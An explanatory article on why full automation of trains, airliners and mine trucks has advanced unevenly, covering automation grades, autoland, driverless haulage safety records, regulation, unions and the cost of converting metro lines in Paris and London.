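# Why full automation stalls in rail, aviation and mining, and what that predicts for AI agents

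## What does full automation mean in rail, aviation and mining?

In transport and mining, full automation means running a vehicle with no person aboard who has to drive it or keep it safe. Some metros and many of the giant trucks in open-pit mines run this way. Most trains do not, and every airliner still has pilots, although automatic systems already do much of the driving and flying. People who study these industries disagree about why the crews remain. That disagreement now matters for AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction) because companies must decide how far to let them act alone, and railways, airlines and mines have faced a similar choice for decades.

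It is puzzling that so few trains are fully automated, since they follow fixed tracks on a timetable and metro operators have run trains without staff aboard since 1981. At the end of 2023, lines without onboard staff made up only 11 percent of the world's metro length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from UITP, the international association of public transport. On ordinary railways, nearly every train has a driver. In a 2024 forum essay, a non-driver in Switzerland who had long waited for self-driving cars noticed that trains did not drive themselves either. Railways looked nearly ideal for automation to the author, with set routes and speeds, cameras good enough to spot obstacles, control centres that could step in, and wages high enough to be worth saving. The author blamed weak competition, resistance from workers, and the law.

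That diagnosis assumes the technology is ready and the savings are real. The essay's figures give some reason to doubt the savings. Labour makes up about 60 percent of the expenses of New York's transit agency, but only about 20 percent of its employees work in subway operations. If those employees earn average pay, dismissing them all would cut expenses by roughly 12 percent. Dismissing only the train drivers would save less, and the agency would have to pay for new signalling and other equipment out of those savings.

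### Who does what on a train

Railways measure automation in four grades, GoA1 to GoA4. The table below draws on EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), a specification from a group of European railways, and on the plainer definitions of Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body.

| Task | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the train | Driver | Driver | Automatic system | Automatic system |
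| Driving and stopping | Driver | Automatic system | Automatic system | Automatic system |
| Doors | Driver or platform staff | Driver, platform staff or automatic system | Attendant, platform staff or automatic system | Automatic system |
| Watching the track | Driver | Driver | Automatic system | Automatic system |
| Emergencies | Driver, with platform staff | Driver, with help from automatic systems | Attendant or platform staff, with automatic systems | Automatic systems, under remote supervision |

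The table omits train separation because it hardly changes between grades. In EUG's scheme, signalling equipment keeps trains apart and enforces the speed limit at every grade, including GoA1. The driver watches the track and provides some judgement when things break. Equipment takes over watching the track between GoA2 and GoA3, a step most railways have not taken. Little can get onto the rails in a tunnel with platform screen doors, but on an open line with level crossings, the equipment has to recognise obstacles such as a stranded car in the rain.

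A railway can stay at GoA2 for a long time. According to *Automated metros* (2026), a brochure from the Paris metro's operator, RATP Group, an automatic system drove trains on 90 percent of the network by 1979, with staff still aboard. The city's first line without onboard staff opened in 1998.

Under EUG's definition, a metro running at GoA4, or unattended operation, can carry staff who help passengers, as long as nobody aboard is competent to operate the train. A train's grade can also change. If a staff member takes over the driving on a GoA4 train, EUG reclassifies the operation as GoA2 or GoA1, depending on whether automatic driving still works.

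Loose use of the word "automated" causes confusion. UITP dates metro automation from 1981, while others date it from the 1960s. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since 1968 with an operator in the cab, so the line counts as automated only if the definition allows for one.

### What an autopilot leaves to the pilots

An airliner's autopilot holds the course and height the pilots choose, and a linked system adjusts engine power to hold the speed. The pilots enter the route into the flight computer, and the aircraft follows it, levelling off at the heights they have set. In 2016 the US aviation regulator was using an estimate that automation is on for 90 percent of flight time.

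Even when an autopilot is on, it depends on the pilots. BALPA, the British pilots' union, stresses that these systems do only what pilots instruct them to do, and that a pilot can set up an automatic climb in numerous ways. The union has an interest in stressing the pilot's role, but the US regulator's position is similar. In a policy statement that dates from 1999, the FAA (2022) expects crews to notice when an autopilot is not flying safely and to correct it in time. The FAA also cites guidance that at least one pilot should monitor the autopilot throughout.

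Automatic landing, or autoland, goes further. According to *Autoland* (2022), an entry in SKYbrary's aviation safety encyclopedia, the pilots program the approach, configure the aircraft for landing and engage the autopilot. The system then operates the flight controls and engines down to the runway. On some Airbus types it also steers along the centre line and, with the automatic brakes, brings the aircraft to a stop. The pilots can break off the landing at any point before they select reverse thrust, and they taxi the aircraft to the gate.

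What happens when an automatic landing system fails depends on the equipment installed. A "fail operational" system has at least two autopilots engaged, so the landing can continue if one fails. A "fail passive" system usually has one. If it fails, the aircraft does not veer sharply off its path, but a pilot must take control at once and climb away unless the runway is clearly in view. Even with better equipment, the safety case still includes the pilot. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability*, a European certification text for landings in very poor visibility, provides for a manual landing if the system or its radio signal fails in the last moments of the approach.

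Autoland is also limited by its dependence on guidance signals from equipment at the airport. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) lists wind, runway slope and weight among the many variables that complicate its tuning, and regulators certify it only within stated limits. The European Commission reports estimates that around 1 percent of commercial flights use autoland, and BALPA's figure is slightly lower. This low usage is weak evidence about what the equipment can do, because engineers built autoland for weather in which pilots cannot land by eye, and the weather is usually better than that.

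### Mine trucks, and why the setting matters

A driverless mine truck is a haul truck, typically of about 300 tonnes, that locates itself by satellite, senses its surroundings and drives itself through the pit at up to about 50 km/h, according to the trade publication CCE Online News. It is part of an autonomous haulage system, which links the whole fleet through a site map, a communications network and a control room.

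The surroundings of a truck that size are easier to control than a train's, though the truck itself is hardly easier to automate. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, lists three things that determine how far a vehicle can be automated: the type of infrastructure, the degree of control over the environment, and whether the service carries passengers or goods. Mine trucks do well on all three because they carry rock on fenced private roads. Metros carry passengers, but tunnels and barriers protect the track. Ordinary railways lack this protection. Much of the difference between a driverless metro and a crewed regional train is in the operating domain, the engineering term for the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

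Railways have a simpler operating domain than roads, but one derailment can do far more harm than one car crash, so people may tolerate fewer errors from an automatic train. ITF reports this as the view of experts at a 2023 roundtable. The report is mostly about road vehicles, and nobody at the roundtable measured public tolerance. The view is still a useful corrective to the forum essay, because a task that is simple to automate can be hard to get permission for.

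### Four meanings of "human control"

Arguments about keeping humans in control often go wrong because the phrase covers four different jobs.

- Operating is doing the task from moment to moment, as a GoA1 driver does.
- Being aboard to take over is what a GoA3 attendant does, and what pilots do during an automatic landing.
- Supervising remotely means watching one or more vehicles from elsewhere with some power to intervene. Controllers of unattended metros do this, and so do the staff of a mine's control room.
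- Being answerable means bearing the responsibility, in law or before an employer, when something goes wrong.

A metro that moves to GoA4 removes only the staff who operate the train or ride along to take over if needed. Remote supervisors stay, and someone is still accountable. ITF notes that a human driver is responsible for the consequences of driving, so responsibility and liability fall on the same person. Without a driver, they may fall on different parties, such as the company that runs the service and the firm that wrote the software.

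In aviation, the line between operating and standing by is blurred. According to a summary by AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA defines managing the flight path as controlling where the aircraft goes, "whether by automation or hand-flying". By that definition, a pilot who isn't touching the controls is still operating the aircraft. So a passenger who thinks the plane flies itself and a captain who feels fully in charge may both be right about the same flight.

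### Feasible in a trial, in law, or on the balance sheet

"Feasible" also needs defining, because it can mean that a team has demonstrated something in a trial, that a regulator would approve it, or that it is worth its cost. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

Demonstrations are the easiest evidence of automation to find and to read too much into. In January 2020, Airbus (2020) announced an automatic take-off guided by image recognition aboard the aircraft instead of ground equipment. By June, Airbus (2020) had completed the project with automatic taxiing and landing, after more than 500 test flights. About 450 of those flights gathered video to develop the software. Six flights tested autonomous flight itself, with five take-offs and landings each, or about thirty of each manoeuvre. That is enough to show that an aircraft can take off and land this way,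 but far too few to establish how often it would go wrong in airline service.

Main-line rail has a similar gap. Europe's Rail fitted a pilot train with prototypes for operation up to GoA4 and ran it on a stretch of the Kopidlno line in the Czech Republic. The prototypes included separate components to take over the driver's perception and response to incidents, which are the duties a GoA2 driver still has. In remote-driving tests, the train passed an unprotected level crossing and reacted to an obstacle. But the European rules that came into force in 2023 are based on specifications for GoA2, and EUG includes its requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 only for information, so a railway that wants unattended trains has no agreed European standard to build to.

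Approval can also be specific to one site. Under WorkSafe Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2025), a mine has to show that its system is safe and performs as designed. The code covers loaders, drills and dozers as well as trucks. The regulator can assess one fenced site without considering whether the same truck would be safe on a public road.

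Whether automation is worth its cost depends on the buyer. The same equipment may make money on a new railway line, where the builder has to install signalling anyway, but lose money on an old one.

### When has automation stalled?

Automation has stalled when machines do most of the driving or flying but a person stays aboard for years anyway. This happens on many lines and aircraft, for three different reasons. The technology is inadequate if no one has shown the system handling the person's remaining duties in the same operating domain, even if it works well elsewhere. If someone has shown this, the project may still be uneconomic, meaning that the operator would decline it even if every rule and staffing agreement allowed it, because the rebuilding costs more than it saves. If the operator would go ahead under those conditions, the project is blocked, and the binding constraint is the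 obstacle whose removal alone would let it proceed.

The test is harder to apply in practice because rules create costs. A regulator that demands extra sensors can make a profitable conversion unprofitable, and the operator will then truthfully report that converting would lose money. It helps to ask whether the expense would remain if the regulator required only that the automated service be as safe as the crewed one. The test is also harder to apply to public operators, which must consider voters as well as their finances and may not want the savings very much.

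Seven explanations are worth testing against the cases.

- Weak competition leaves an operator with little reason to bother. No rival can offer cheaper rides on the same metro tracks. Airlines compete hard on price, though, and still pay for two pilots, so this cannot explain everything.
- Conversion cost falls on existing lines and sites, which the operator usually has to rebuild while they stay open. RATP Group began the automation work on line 4 of the Paris metro in 2016 and finished it at the end of 2023.
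- Labour resistance includes strikes and lobbying, and also agreements that fix the number of staff on a train. If it is the binding constraint, similar lines should keep or lose their crews according to the strength of their unions.
- Certification may have no place for a vehicle without an operator. ITF notes that authorities license drivers and approve vehicles under separate systems, while an automatic vehicle is both at once.
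- Norms about residual risk, the risk that remains after all required safety measures, may be stricter for machines than for people. ITF finds no settled answer on whether the public would accept a machine that is merely as safe as a human driver, or would want it to be 10 percent or even 100 percent better.
- Liability may deter a company that would have to take on blame which now falls partly on a driver or pilot.
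- Technical inadequacy is the rival that the forum essay passed over most quickly. A freight train can need a mile or more to stop, against about 300 feet for a fast-moving car, as Fortune (2019) reported, and the automatic override that Congress required on US railways handles only a few kinds of emergency, such as a missed signal. The stopping distance is a weaker argument for keeping a driver than it first appears, since a person in the cab often cannot see a mile ahead either. The case for the driver has to rest more on the emergencies that the override does not cover.

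## Why do mines run trucks and trains without drivers?

Mining companies have gone further than airlines or main-line railways in running vehicles without drivers or pilots. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put its first driverless truck to work at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, according to the energy news site BOE Report. Rio Tinto, an Anglo-Australian mining company, now runs 2.4 km ore trains with nobody aboard. But about 94 percent of the world's surface mine trucks still have a driver.

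### One haul cycle

In a haul cycle, a truck drives to an excavator, takes on a load, carries it to a crusher or dump, tips it and returns. With an autonomous haulage system, the cycle starts in a control room, where a controller and the dispatch software assign the truck to an excavator. Staff also have to keep the system's site map consistent with the actual roads.

The system then clears the truck to use a stretch of road. The cleared stretch, or "permission line", appears on screens in nearby crewed vehicles, so their drivers can see where the truck is about to go (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, 2024). The truck follows its lane by satellite and looks for obstacles with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

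A driverless mine truck responds to nearly every problem by stopping. It brakes if another vehicle crosses its permission line, if it strays out of its lane, or if it loses contact with the network. In what operators call exception mode, it applies all its brakes and waits. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air while someone works out what went wrong. Stopping can be hazardous on a wet ramp, though, because hard braking can make a sliding truck slide further.

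If the system fails to complete a tipping assignment at the crusher, a controller in the control room can order the truck to tip after checking the signal lights. Controllers have sometimes tipped trucks on a red light, an error the designers might have expected to eliminate by removing drivers.

Much of the effort goes into keeping crewed vehicles apart from the driverless trucks. Graders, water carts and light vehicles still need to enter the autonomous area, so each carries equipment that reports its position and sets a virtual safety bubble around it. A truck stops if its path overlaps the bubble. Workers can also electronically lock trucks out of a section of the mine before entering it, but trucks have driven into sections that someone forgot to lock. WorkSafe Western Australia recommends giving light vehicles separate roads where possible.

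Automating the trucks therefore means refitting much of the mine. When BHP converted 41 haul trucks at its South Flank iron ore mine in Western Australia, it also had to convert about 185 other vehicles and machines, according to Mining Technology, a trade publication.

### How many trucks are there?

Growth was slow at first. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports estimates by the data firm GlobalData that less than 1 percent of key mobile mining equipment was autonomous or remotely operated by 2020. The firm's later counts of haul trucks, published by Mining Technology and in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (GlobalData, 2026), rise much faster.

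| Month | China | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 562 | 1,518 | 2,080 |
| July 2025 | 2,090 | 1,742 | 3,832 |
| July 2026 | 3,843 | 1,841 | 5,684 |

Almost all of the recent growth has been in China. Outside China, the fleet grew by 15 percent in the first year and by only 6 percent in the second. The world fleet has also grown faster than forecast. In 2025, Mining Technology reported that it would approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but it passed that number within a year.

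Manufacturers' totals look larger. In April 2026 Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck in the "ultra-class", the largest size, according to Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026). The trade publication Skillings reports that EACON, a Chinese automation company, has delivered more than 3,000 trucks and the truck maker Tonly has a contract for 800 more. Krishnan writes in the same publication that CiDi, another Chinese automation company, says its system covers about 1,900 trucks.

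Even without Tonly's contract, these figures add up to about 5,900, and they leave out Caterpillar, one of the biggest suppliers. Komatsu counts trucks it has commissioned and EACON counts trucks it has delivered, while Tonly's 800 are an order. A truck built by one company and automated by another could also be counted twice. GlobalData's figure is the better guide because it counts trucks at mines, but it includes "autonomous-ready" trucks that may still have drivers.

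GlobalData also estimated that 94,207 surface mining trucks were active worldwide in 2023, and expected the number to grow by 2 percent a year. That gives roughly 99,000 in mid-2026, so autonomous and autonomous-ready trucks make up a little under 6 percent of the total. The share is much higher in Australia, at about 17 percent, based on the firm's July 2025 count of 1,024 such trucks and its earlier estimate of 5,994 trucks in all.

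### Why it pays

A mine truck can work day and night, 168 hours a week. Under Suncor and Unifor Local 707-A's *Collective Agreement* (2024), which covers an oil sands mine in Canada, workers on continuous shifts average 42 hours a week, so each truck needs four drivers, plus cover for illness and holidays. *Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, gives a consistent figure of 4.5 people per crewed truck, compared with less than 0.8 per autonomous one.

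A fleet of 41 trucks, the number at South Flank, would need about 185 people with drivers and about 33 without, or roughly 150 fewer jobs. If each job cost the company $100,000 a year (an illustrative figure, not a reported wage), the company would save about $15 million a year.

The trucks also run longer. Chimbwanda and colleagues cite reports that each of Rio Tinto's autonomous trucks ran 700 more hours in 2017 than a crewed one, at a 15 percent lower operating cost. Across 41 trucks, that adds 28,700 hours, more than three trucks could run in a year without stopping.

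The staffing figure may be too high. Suncor, the Canadian oil company in the agreement above, expected a fleet of more than 150 driverless trucks to remove about 500 jobs and create about 100. A net saving of fewer than three jobs per truck would cut the example's saving to about $11 million. The mine has to weigh that saving against the cost of equipping the vehicles, building the wireless network and control room, and retraining the workforce. A large fleet can spread the cost of the network and control room over many trucks.

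High wages strengthen the case for automation. Mining Technology quotes a US government trade agency that links Australian interest in automation to the country's "high cost of labour". Many Australian mines are also remote and struggle to find staff. But Australian wages cannot explain the boom in automation at Chinese coal mines. Skillings attributes it to other features of those mines, including repetitive trips, controlled roads and fleets large enough to justify central dispatch.

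Ownership also makes automation easier in mines. WorkSafe Western Australia describes automation as a commercial decision, though the company must also satisfy the regulator. The same company usually controls the roads, sets the traffic rules, trains the people who follow them, pays for wrecked trucks and keeps the savings. A mine manager can move a road, while a railway may have to negotiate with a town to close a level crossing. David Ticoll, a University of Toronto researcher who studied Suncor's trials, told Global News that driverless trucks were "very easy" to introduce there because mines have no ordinary traffic (*Union outcry as automation eats up 400 oilsands jobs*).

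These conditions also make conversion easier. BHP began converting South Flank's trucks in April 2022 and finished about a year later, opening the mine to autonomous trucks in five zones. It says it finished early and under budget. Converting line 4 of the Paris metro took about seven years. A mine can clear one zone at a time without turning away passengers, so an existing mine is much easier to convert than an existing metro line.

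### Rio Tinto's trains

It is harder to keep the public away from a railway than from a mine. Rio Tinto's iron ore railway in the Pilbara, in northern Western Australia, links 16 mines to the coast and has 42 public level crossings. AutoHaul, its driverless train system, is therefore a better test than driverless trucks of whether vehicles can run unattended where the public can reach them.

Rio Tinto took about a decade to introduce driverless trains. The project was part of an automation programme the company launched in 2008, according to RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations* (2018). Trains began running autonomously in early 2017, at first with a driver aboard to monitor them, and at the end of that year the company completed a pilot on a 100 km route, as Rail UK reports. By the end of March 2018, trains were covering about 65 percent of their distance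 autonomously, according to Engineering News' *Rio gets accreditation for AutoHaul*. Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator approved the driverless operation that May. At that point Rio Tinto planned to finish by the end of 2018, and National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* dates the system's introduction to 2019.

Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, told the Skills Hub that winning over the regulator was "one of the biggest challenges". Independent safety assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia had to sign off on the system. Rio Tinto took regulators on test runs during development, so they were already familiar with the system and its safety strategy when they had to decide.

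The level crossings needed work. Besides the 42 public crossings, the line had 61 private ones that gave access to farms and public utilities. Rio Tinto replaced the bumper gates at the private crossings with new procedures, trained the people who used these crossings, and consulted landholders and utility companies.

Much of the project's cost must have gone into this kind of preparation. Rio Tinto's staff wrote more than 1,000 documents on how to operate and maintain the system, and the company took drivers, controllers and maintenance workers off their normal duties to test it and teach their colleagues. Costa says adoption was slow at first, then sped up sharply once the technology and training were ready.

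AutoHaul is evidence that the technology can handle a long railway with level crossings. It is weaker evidence about public freight railways, which may serve many customers, share track with passenger trains and face rules about crews. Rio Tinto's trains carry one company's ore through thinly populated country, and staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, set the trains' routes.

### Are driverless trucks safer?

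In the best-known accident, an autonomous truck collided with a water cart at BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2014. A controller had sent the truck to loop round under an excavator, using an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the cart's driver, coming the other way, did not know that the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries.

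That sort of encounter is the most common problem on record. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries from the state's regulator of incidents involving autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle crossed a truck's permission line, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. Some drivers of crewed vehicles had misread their warning screen or had been looking at it instead of the road. One drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a truck, perhaps trusting it to stop.

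Equipment can also endanger people while working as designed. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped after a communications trailer failed. When workers went to recover the trucks, other people switched off the position equipment in nearby light vehicles. This removed the virtual bubbles that were holding the trucks in exception mode, and the trucks drove off as the workers tried to board. One was already entering a cab, and the other had to step out of the way.

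None of the haul-truck incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe killed anyone. According to BOE Report, Rio Tinto said in 2018 that its autonomous trucks had moved a billion tonnes of material without being in an accident that caused an injury. By contrast, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* records that a driver died in August 2018 after losing control of a loaded truck on a ramp. Autonomous trucks can lose control too. One slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto its cab, but no one was inside.

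Mining companies report large safety improvements. Truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which the company introduced autonomous trucks there, according to an analysis of the mine's records. Rio Tinto reports about one-tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at its sites with drivers. Both figures rest on company records, and a site that rebuilds its roads and retrains its workers for automation would probably have fewer accidents even if it kept its drivers. Automation still plausibly improves safety, because it takes the driver, the person most exposed to a rollover or collision, out of the cab.

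There is less evidence about China, where about two-thirds of the driverless trucks now work. There is also not yet enough evidence to establish how rare a fatal accident would be. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that one could happen if a driver trusted a truck to stop and the truck then lost traction.

### What regulators ask of a mine

Western Australia approved its code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, the year after the water-cart collision. A group of mining companies, equipment makers and officials had drafted it. A company that wants to automate a new mine must submit a project management plan, and at an existing mine it should add to its current plan. The plan covers the truck system and its limits, the control room, the boundaries of the autonomous area, training, emergencies and how equipment enters a safe state when it fails.

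The code calls for safety equal to or better than a crewed mine's, even when communications fail. Its reporting rules focus on the most serious failures, so a company must report a truck that fails to stop on command but doesn't have to report one that fails to start.

An aviation regulator certifies an aircraft design, and many airlines can then fly it on many routes, so the evidence has to cover all the conditions the aircraft might meet. Western Australia instead judges the truck at one site. The equipment maker supplies performance data and describes the residual risk, and if the truck cannot cope with pedestrians, the mining company can keep them out. But the next mine needs its own plan, even if it buys the same model of truck.

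This flexibility can leave gaps. After two autonomous trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar in 2019, Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* noted that the code had no specific guidance on heavy rain and mentioned only in general terms stopping work in adverse weather. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also criticise existing guidance for its inadequate coverage of how people and machines work together.

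The United States has no such code, and Chimbwanda and colleagues regard its lack of specific rules as a barrier to adoption. Some American mines are still adopting driverless trucks. Komatsu's 1,000th went to a gold mine in Nevada, and the copper producer Freeport-McMoRan is converting about 30 trucks in Arizona.

### Unions and jobs

Unions have objected to driverless trucks without preventing their use. When Suncor announced its plans in January 2018, the national president of Unifor, the union representing its workers, said experienced operators would always have a role in the oil sands and that it was "a mistake to think otherwise". Unifor's *Driverless trucks aren’t the solution for Suncor* (2018) also called for a "just transition" where job losses were unavoidable.

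The two sides were already negotiating at the time of the public statement. A Unifor representative told Global News that the union had worked with Suncor to ensure that no permanent, full-time employee would be laid off. The company also promised to retrain workers whose jobs disappeared.

Suncor then went ahead with automation. It had 91 autonomous trucks at its main site by the end of 2024 and almost 120 in 2025, according to Suncor's *The future of Canadian mining is autonomous*. International Mining's *Suncor on its record autonomous ultraclass truck fleet* (2025) reports that driverless trucks moved all the ore there by July 2025. Suncor has since launched autonomous haulage at a second mine, Mildred Lake, where it plans a fleet of 70.

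The 2024 agreement between Suncor and the union helps explain how the two sides handle the move to driverless trucks. Managers keep every power that the agreement does not restrict, and the union may not strike while it is in force. If the company creates a new kind of job, the union can challenge the salary and take the dispute to arbitration. Separately, as more driverless trucks arrived, Unifor secured a commitment to make 300 temporary positions permanent by the end of 2024, including jobs for heavy equipment operators.

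Some people may still have lost work despite the promise to permanent staff. A company can shrink its workforce by letting temporary contracts end or by not replacing retirees, and neither counts as a layoff of permanent staff. Suncor's forecast of 400 fewer jobs and the union's assurance can therefore both be true.

Rio Tinto took a similar approach with its train drivers. Costa says the company intended for nobody to lose their job. The workforce was ageing, and some drivers left as the work changed. Rio Tinto kept enough of the others to shunt trains and recover broken-down ones. Australian unions have also raised the issue of safety. After an incident with an autonomous truck at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a union official told Australia's Mining Monthly that the union was constantly talking to the government and the regulator about mine safety, including automation.

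New jobs have appeared in control rooms, and some are demanding. One controller said each controller looked after about 25 trucks on average and called the work "relentless". Mining companies have had trouble recruiting and keeping controllers, and the shortage adds to the workload of those who stay. Other industries also face the question of how well people can supervise so many vehicles.

### Where drivers remain

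Adoption is concentrated in a few very large mines. Robarts reports that GlobalData tracks almost 300 mines with autonomous or remotely operated equipment, and that ten of them have 30 percent of that equipment. The largest fleet in 2025, at the Baishihu coal mine in China, had 420 trucks.

Automation is harder to justify financially at smaller mines. Based on the staffing figures above, a mine with six trucks would save about 22 jobs but would still need a network, a control room and people to run them. Robarts lists high capital costs, poor connectivity, old equipment and uncertain returns among the reasons for slow uptake, particularly at smaller mines. A mine with a short remaining life also has less time to recover the investment. WorkSafe Western Australia says automation best suits large, continuous operations and may work less well where the ore body is geologically complex.

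Retrofitting could change this. At the Havana Pit, a gold mine in Western Australia, EACON has automated six existing Komatsu trucks, which now run day and night shifts. Heidelberg Materials, which makes building materials, plans to automate more than 100 trucks at its sites worldwide with a system from the American company Pronto. If such projects make money, the price of the system was the main obstacle at small sites.

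Satellite signals do not reach vehicles underground, so they need another way to find their position, and the tunnels make communications harder. Many mines have settled for partial automation. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that semi-autonomous loaders, which scoop up ore and carry it to a dumping point, were among the most common automated machines in mines up to 2022. Taking loader operators out of the cab reduces their exposure to diesel fumes, vibration and collisions, but they often still operate the machine remotely for part of the job.

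Mines also keep drivers when their trucks come from different manufacturers. At the Salobo copper mine in Brazil, 19 Komatsu trucks run without drivers, while the Caterpillar trucks beside them still have crews because they aren't set up to work with Komatsu's system. Caterpillar sells its own autonomous system, but to automate every truck, the mine would have to run both systems side by side or retrofit the whole fleet with a third.

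## Why are new metro lines driverless while most old ones keep drivers?

Most driverless metro lines were built that way, and converting old lines is still rare. A new line needs signalling and trains anyway, while an old one often has equipment that still works and tunnels with no room for the changes automation requires.

### How much metro runs unattended?

In 2023, the world had 1,686 km of unattended metro, 9 percent of all metro routes, according to a count by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, reported by Rollingstock World. UITP's separate statistics give 11 percent, probably because the two counts define a metro differently. *Libérer tout le potentiel du métro automatique*, a study by RATP Group's international subsidiary, RATP Dev, puts the 2026 total at more than 2,300 km.

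Forecasts of automated metro growth have had mixed success. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) put the total at 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and forecast that it would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects went to plan, but it grew by 64 percent. An older forecast of 2,200 km by 2025, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, was about right. UITP and Roland Berger now expect more than 3,400 km by 2030. That is roughly the 2023 network plus the 1,751 km of projects under way, so it leaves little room for delays.

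These totals include both new lines and conversions, but conversions can account for only a small part of them. In 2021, London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* counted four completed conversions, in Nuremberg, Paris and Singapore, although more than 100 of the world's metro systems date from before 2000. Paris has since finished another, and *Research* by Community of Metros, a group of metros that compare their performance, mentions several more in progress, including line 6 in Madrid. By contrast, Railway PRO's *Study* notes that Riyadh built six automated lines, totaling 176 km, in a single phase.

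A new line can still need drivers if it is not self-contained. London's Elizabeth line has new central tunnels with walkways and platform doors, but its trains continue onto ordinary railways towards Heathrow, Reading and Shenfield. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, gave that as the reason the line could not go driverless, according to Barnet Post's *TfL rejects driverless trains* (2022).

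### What a conversion involves

The operator first needs signalling that can drive every train and track its position. Many old lines already have some of this because they run at GoA2. The operator must then buy new trains or refit the old ones to run without anyone aboard to close the doors or deal with a fault. It also needs a control centre where staff can supervise the trains and talk to passengers.

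Adding platform doors, which keep people off the track, to an existing line can also require major work on the platforms. TfL's *Platform Edge Doors* put the cost for three Underground lines at £655 million in 2019 prices, before signalling changes or any allowance for risk. The doors themselves accounted for about £292 million, and strengthening and levelling the platforms to take them would have cost about the same.

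Some platforms are also the wrong shape for platform doors. Trains have straight sides, so a curved platform leaves gaps that need mechanical fillers, and a carriage can overhang the edge where a door would stand. At Turnham Green in west London, trains from two lines can use the same platforms, but their doors are in different places. London Reconnections points out that platform doors built for one line's trains would prevent the other line's trains from serving the station.

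Evacuation is even harder. If a train loses power in a tunnel, a driver can lead the passengers out. Without staff aboard, some passengers will get out by themselves, and they need somewhere safe to walk. New metro tunnels have walkways, but London's deep Tube tunnels are barely wider than the trains. London's deputy mayor for transport told the city's assembly in 2022 that adding walkways and emergency access would mean widening entire tunnels, at "enormous scale and cost", according to Barnet Post.

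Crewed and driverless trains also usually share the line while the operator phases out the old fleet. During that time, the signalling has to control both kinds of train, the platform doors have to fit both, and staff have to know two sets of procedures.

The cost of converting a line depends heavily on timing. Signalling, trains and platforms wear out at different times, and an operator that converts early throws away equipment with years of life left. The International Railway Journal reported UITP's view that an operator can recover the investment within a decade if it converts when the existing equipment is due for replacement.

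### Paris

The first big success was in Paris, where RATP Group finished converting line 1, the oldest and busiest on its metro, to driverless operation in 2012. The line carries 750,000 passengers a day, and the company says it avoided major interruptions by doing most of the work at night. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) cites a reported payback period of 15 years, which is longer than UITP's figure of a decade but still a respectable return for a railway.

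Line 1 was also fairly easy to convert. As Hawkins notes, it runs in shallow tunnels wide enough for two tracks, its stations are close together, and most of its platforms are straight.

Line 4 followed at the end of 2023, at a cost of about €480 million. Workers installed 1,062 platform doors, and each was working when service resumed the morning after its installation. Île-de-France Mobilités, the regional transport authority, paid for the whole project, so RATP Group did not have to recover the money from fares.

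Paris has more experience of conversion than almost any other city, and it still chooses its lines one at a time. Line 13 is next. The regional authority voted for the conversion in 2022, Siemens won the automation contract in 2025, and new trains are due from 2027. RATP Group expects to finish by 2035 and projects that 11 of the 16 metro lines it runs in Paris will still have drivers then.

The results look good so far. RATP Group reports that traffic regularity rose from 79 to 98 percent after automation, and Railway PRO reports that line 4 uses 15 percent less energy. RATP sells its expertise to other cities, so it has a reason to advertise these figures. It also replaced much of the old equipment during the conversions, which would have brought some of the improvement even with drivers in the cabs.

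### London

London has spent years discussing driverless trains without converting a line. In July 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said they should be a condition of government funding for Transport for London, which had lost much of its fare income in the pandemic. Part of the appeal was that they might weaken the unions. A decade earlier, as mayor, Johnson had told London Assembly members that spending on capacity should come first.

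That autumn someone leaked TfL's own analysis to ASLEF, the train drivers' union. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* quotes the main findings. Unattended operation across the network would need more than £7 billion of capital spending. Extra revenue and lower running costs would recover only about a fifth of that, leaving TfL £5.6 billion worse off. No line would cover its costs over the life of the equipment.

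The projected staff savings were small because TfL's analysts thought most trains would still need an attendant, given London's narrow tunnels, long gaps between some stations and awkward platforms. Attendants would need fewer qualifications than drivers, but Hawkins concludes that employing them would cancel most of the savings.

Many of the benefits also did not depend on removing the driver. TfL could install platform doors and level boarding for passengers on a crewed line. The largest gains on upgraded lines come from automatic driving at GoA2, which much of the Underground already has. Hawkins adds that unattended trains might be slower, because they would wait at each station while the gap fillers extended and withdrew.

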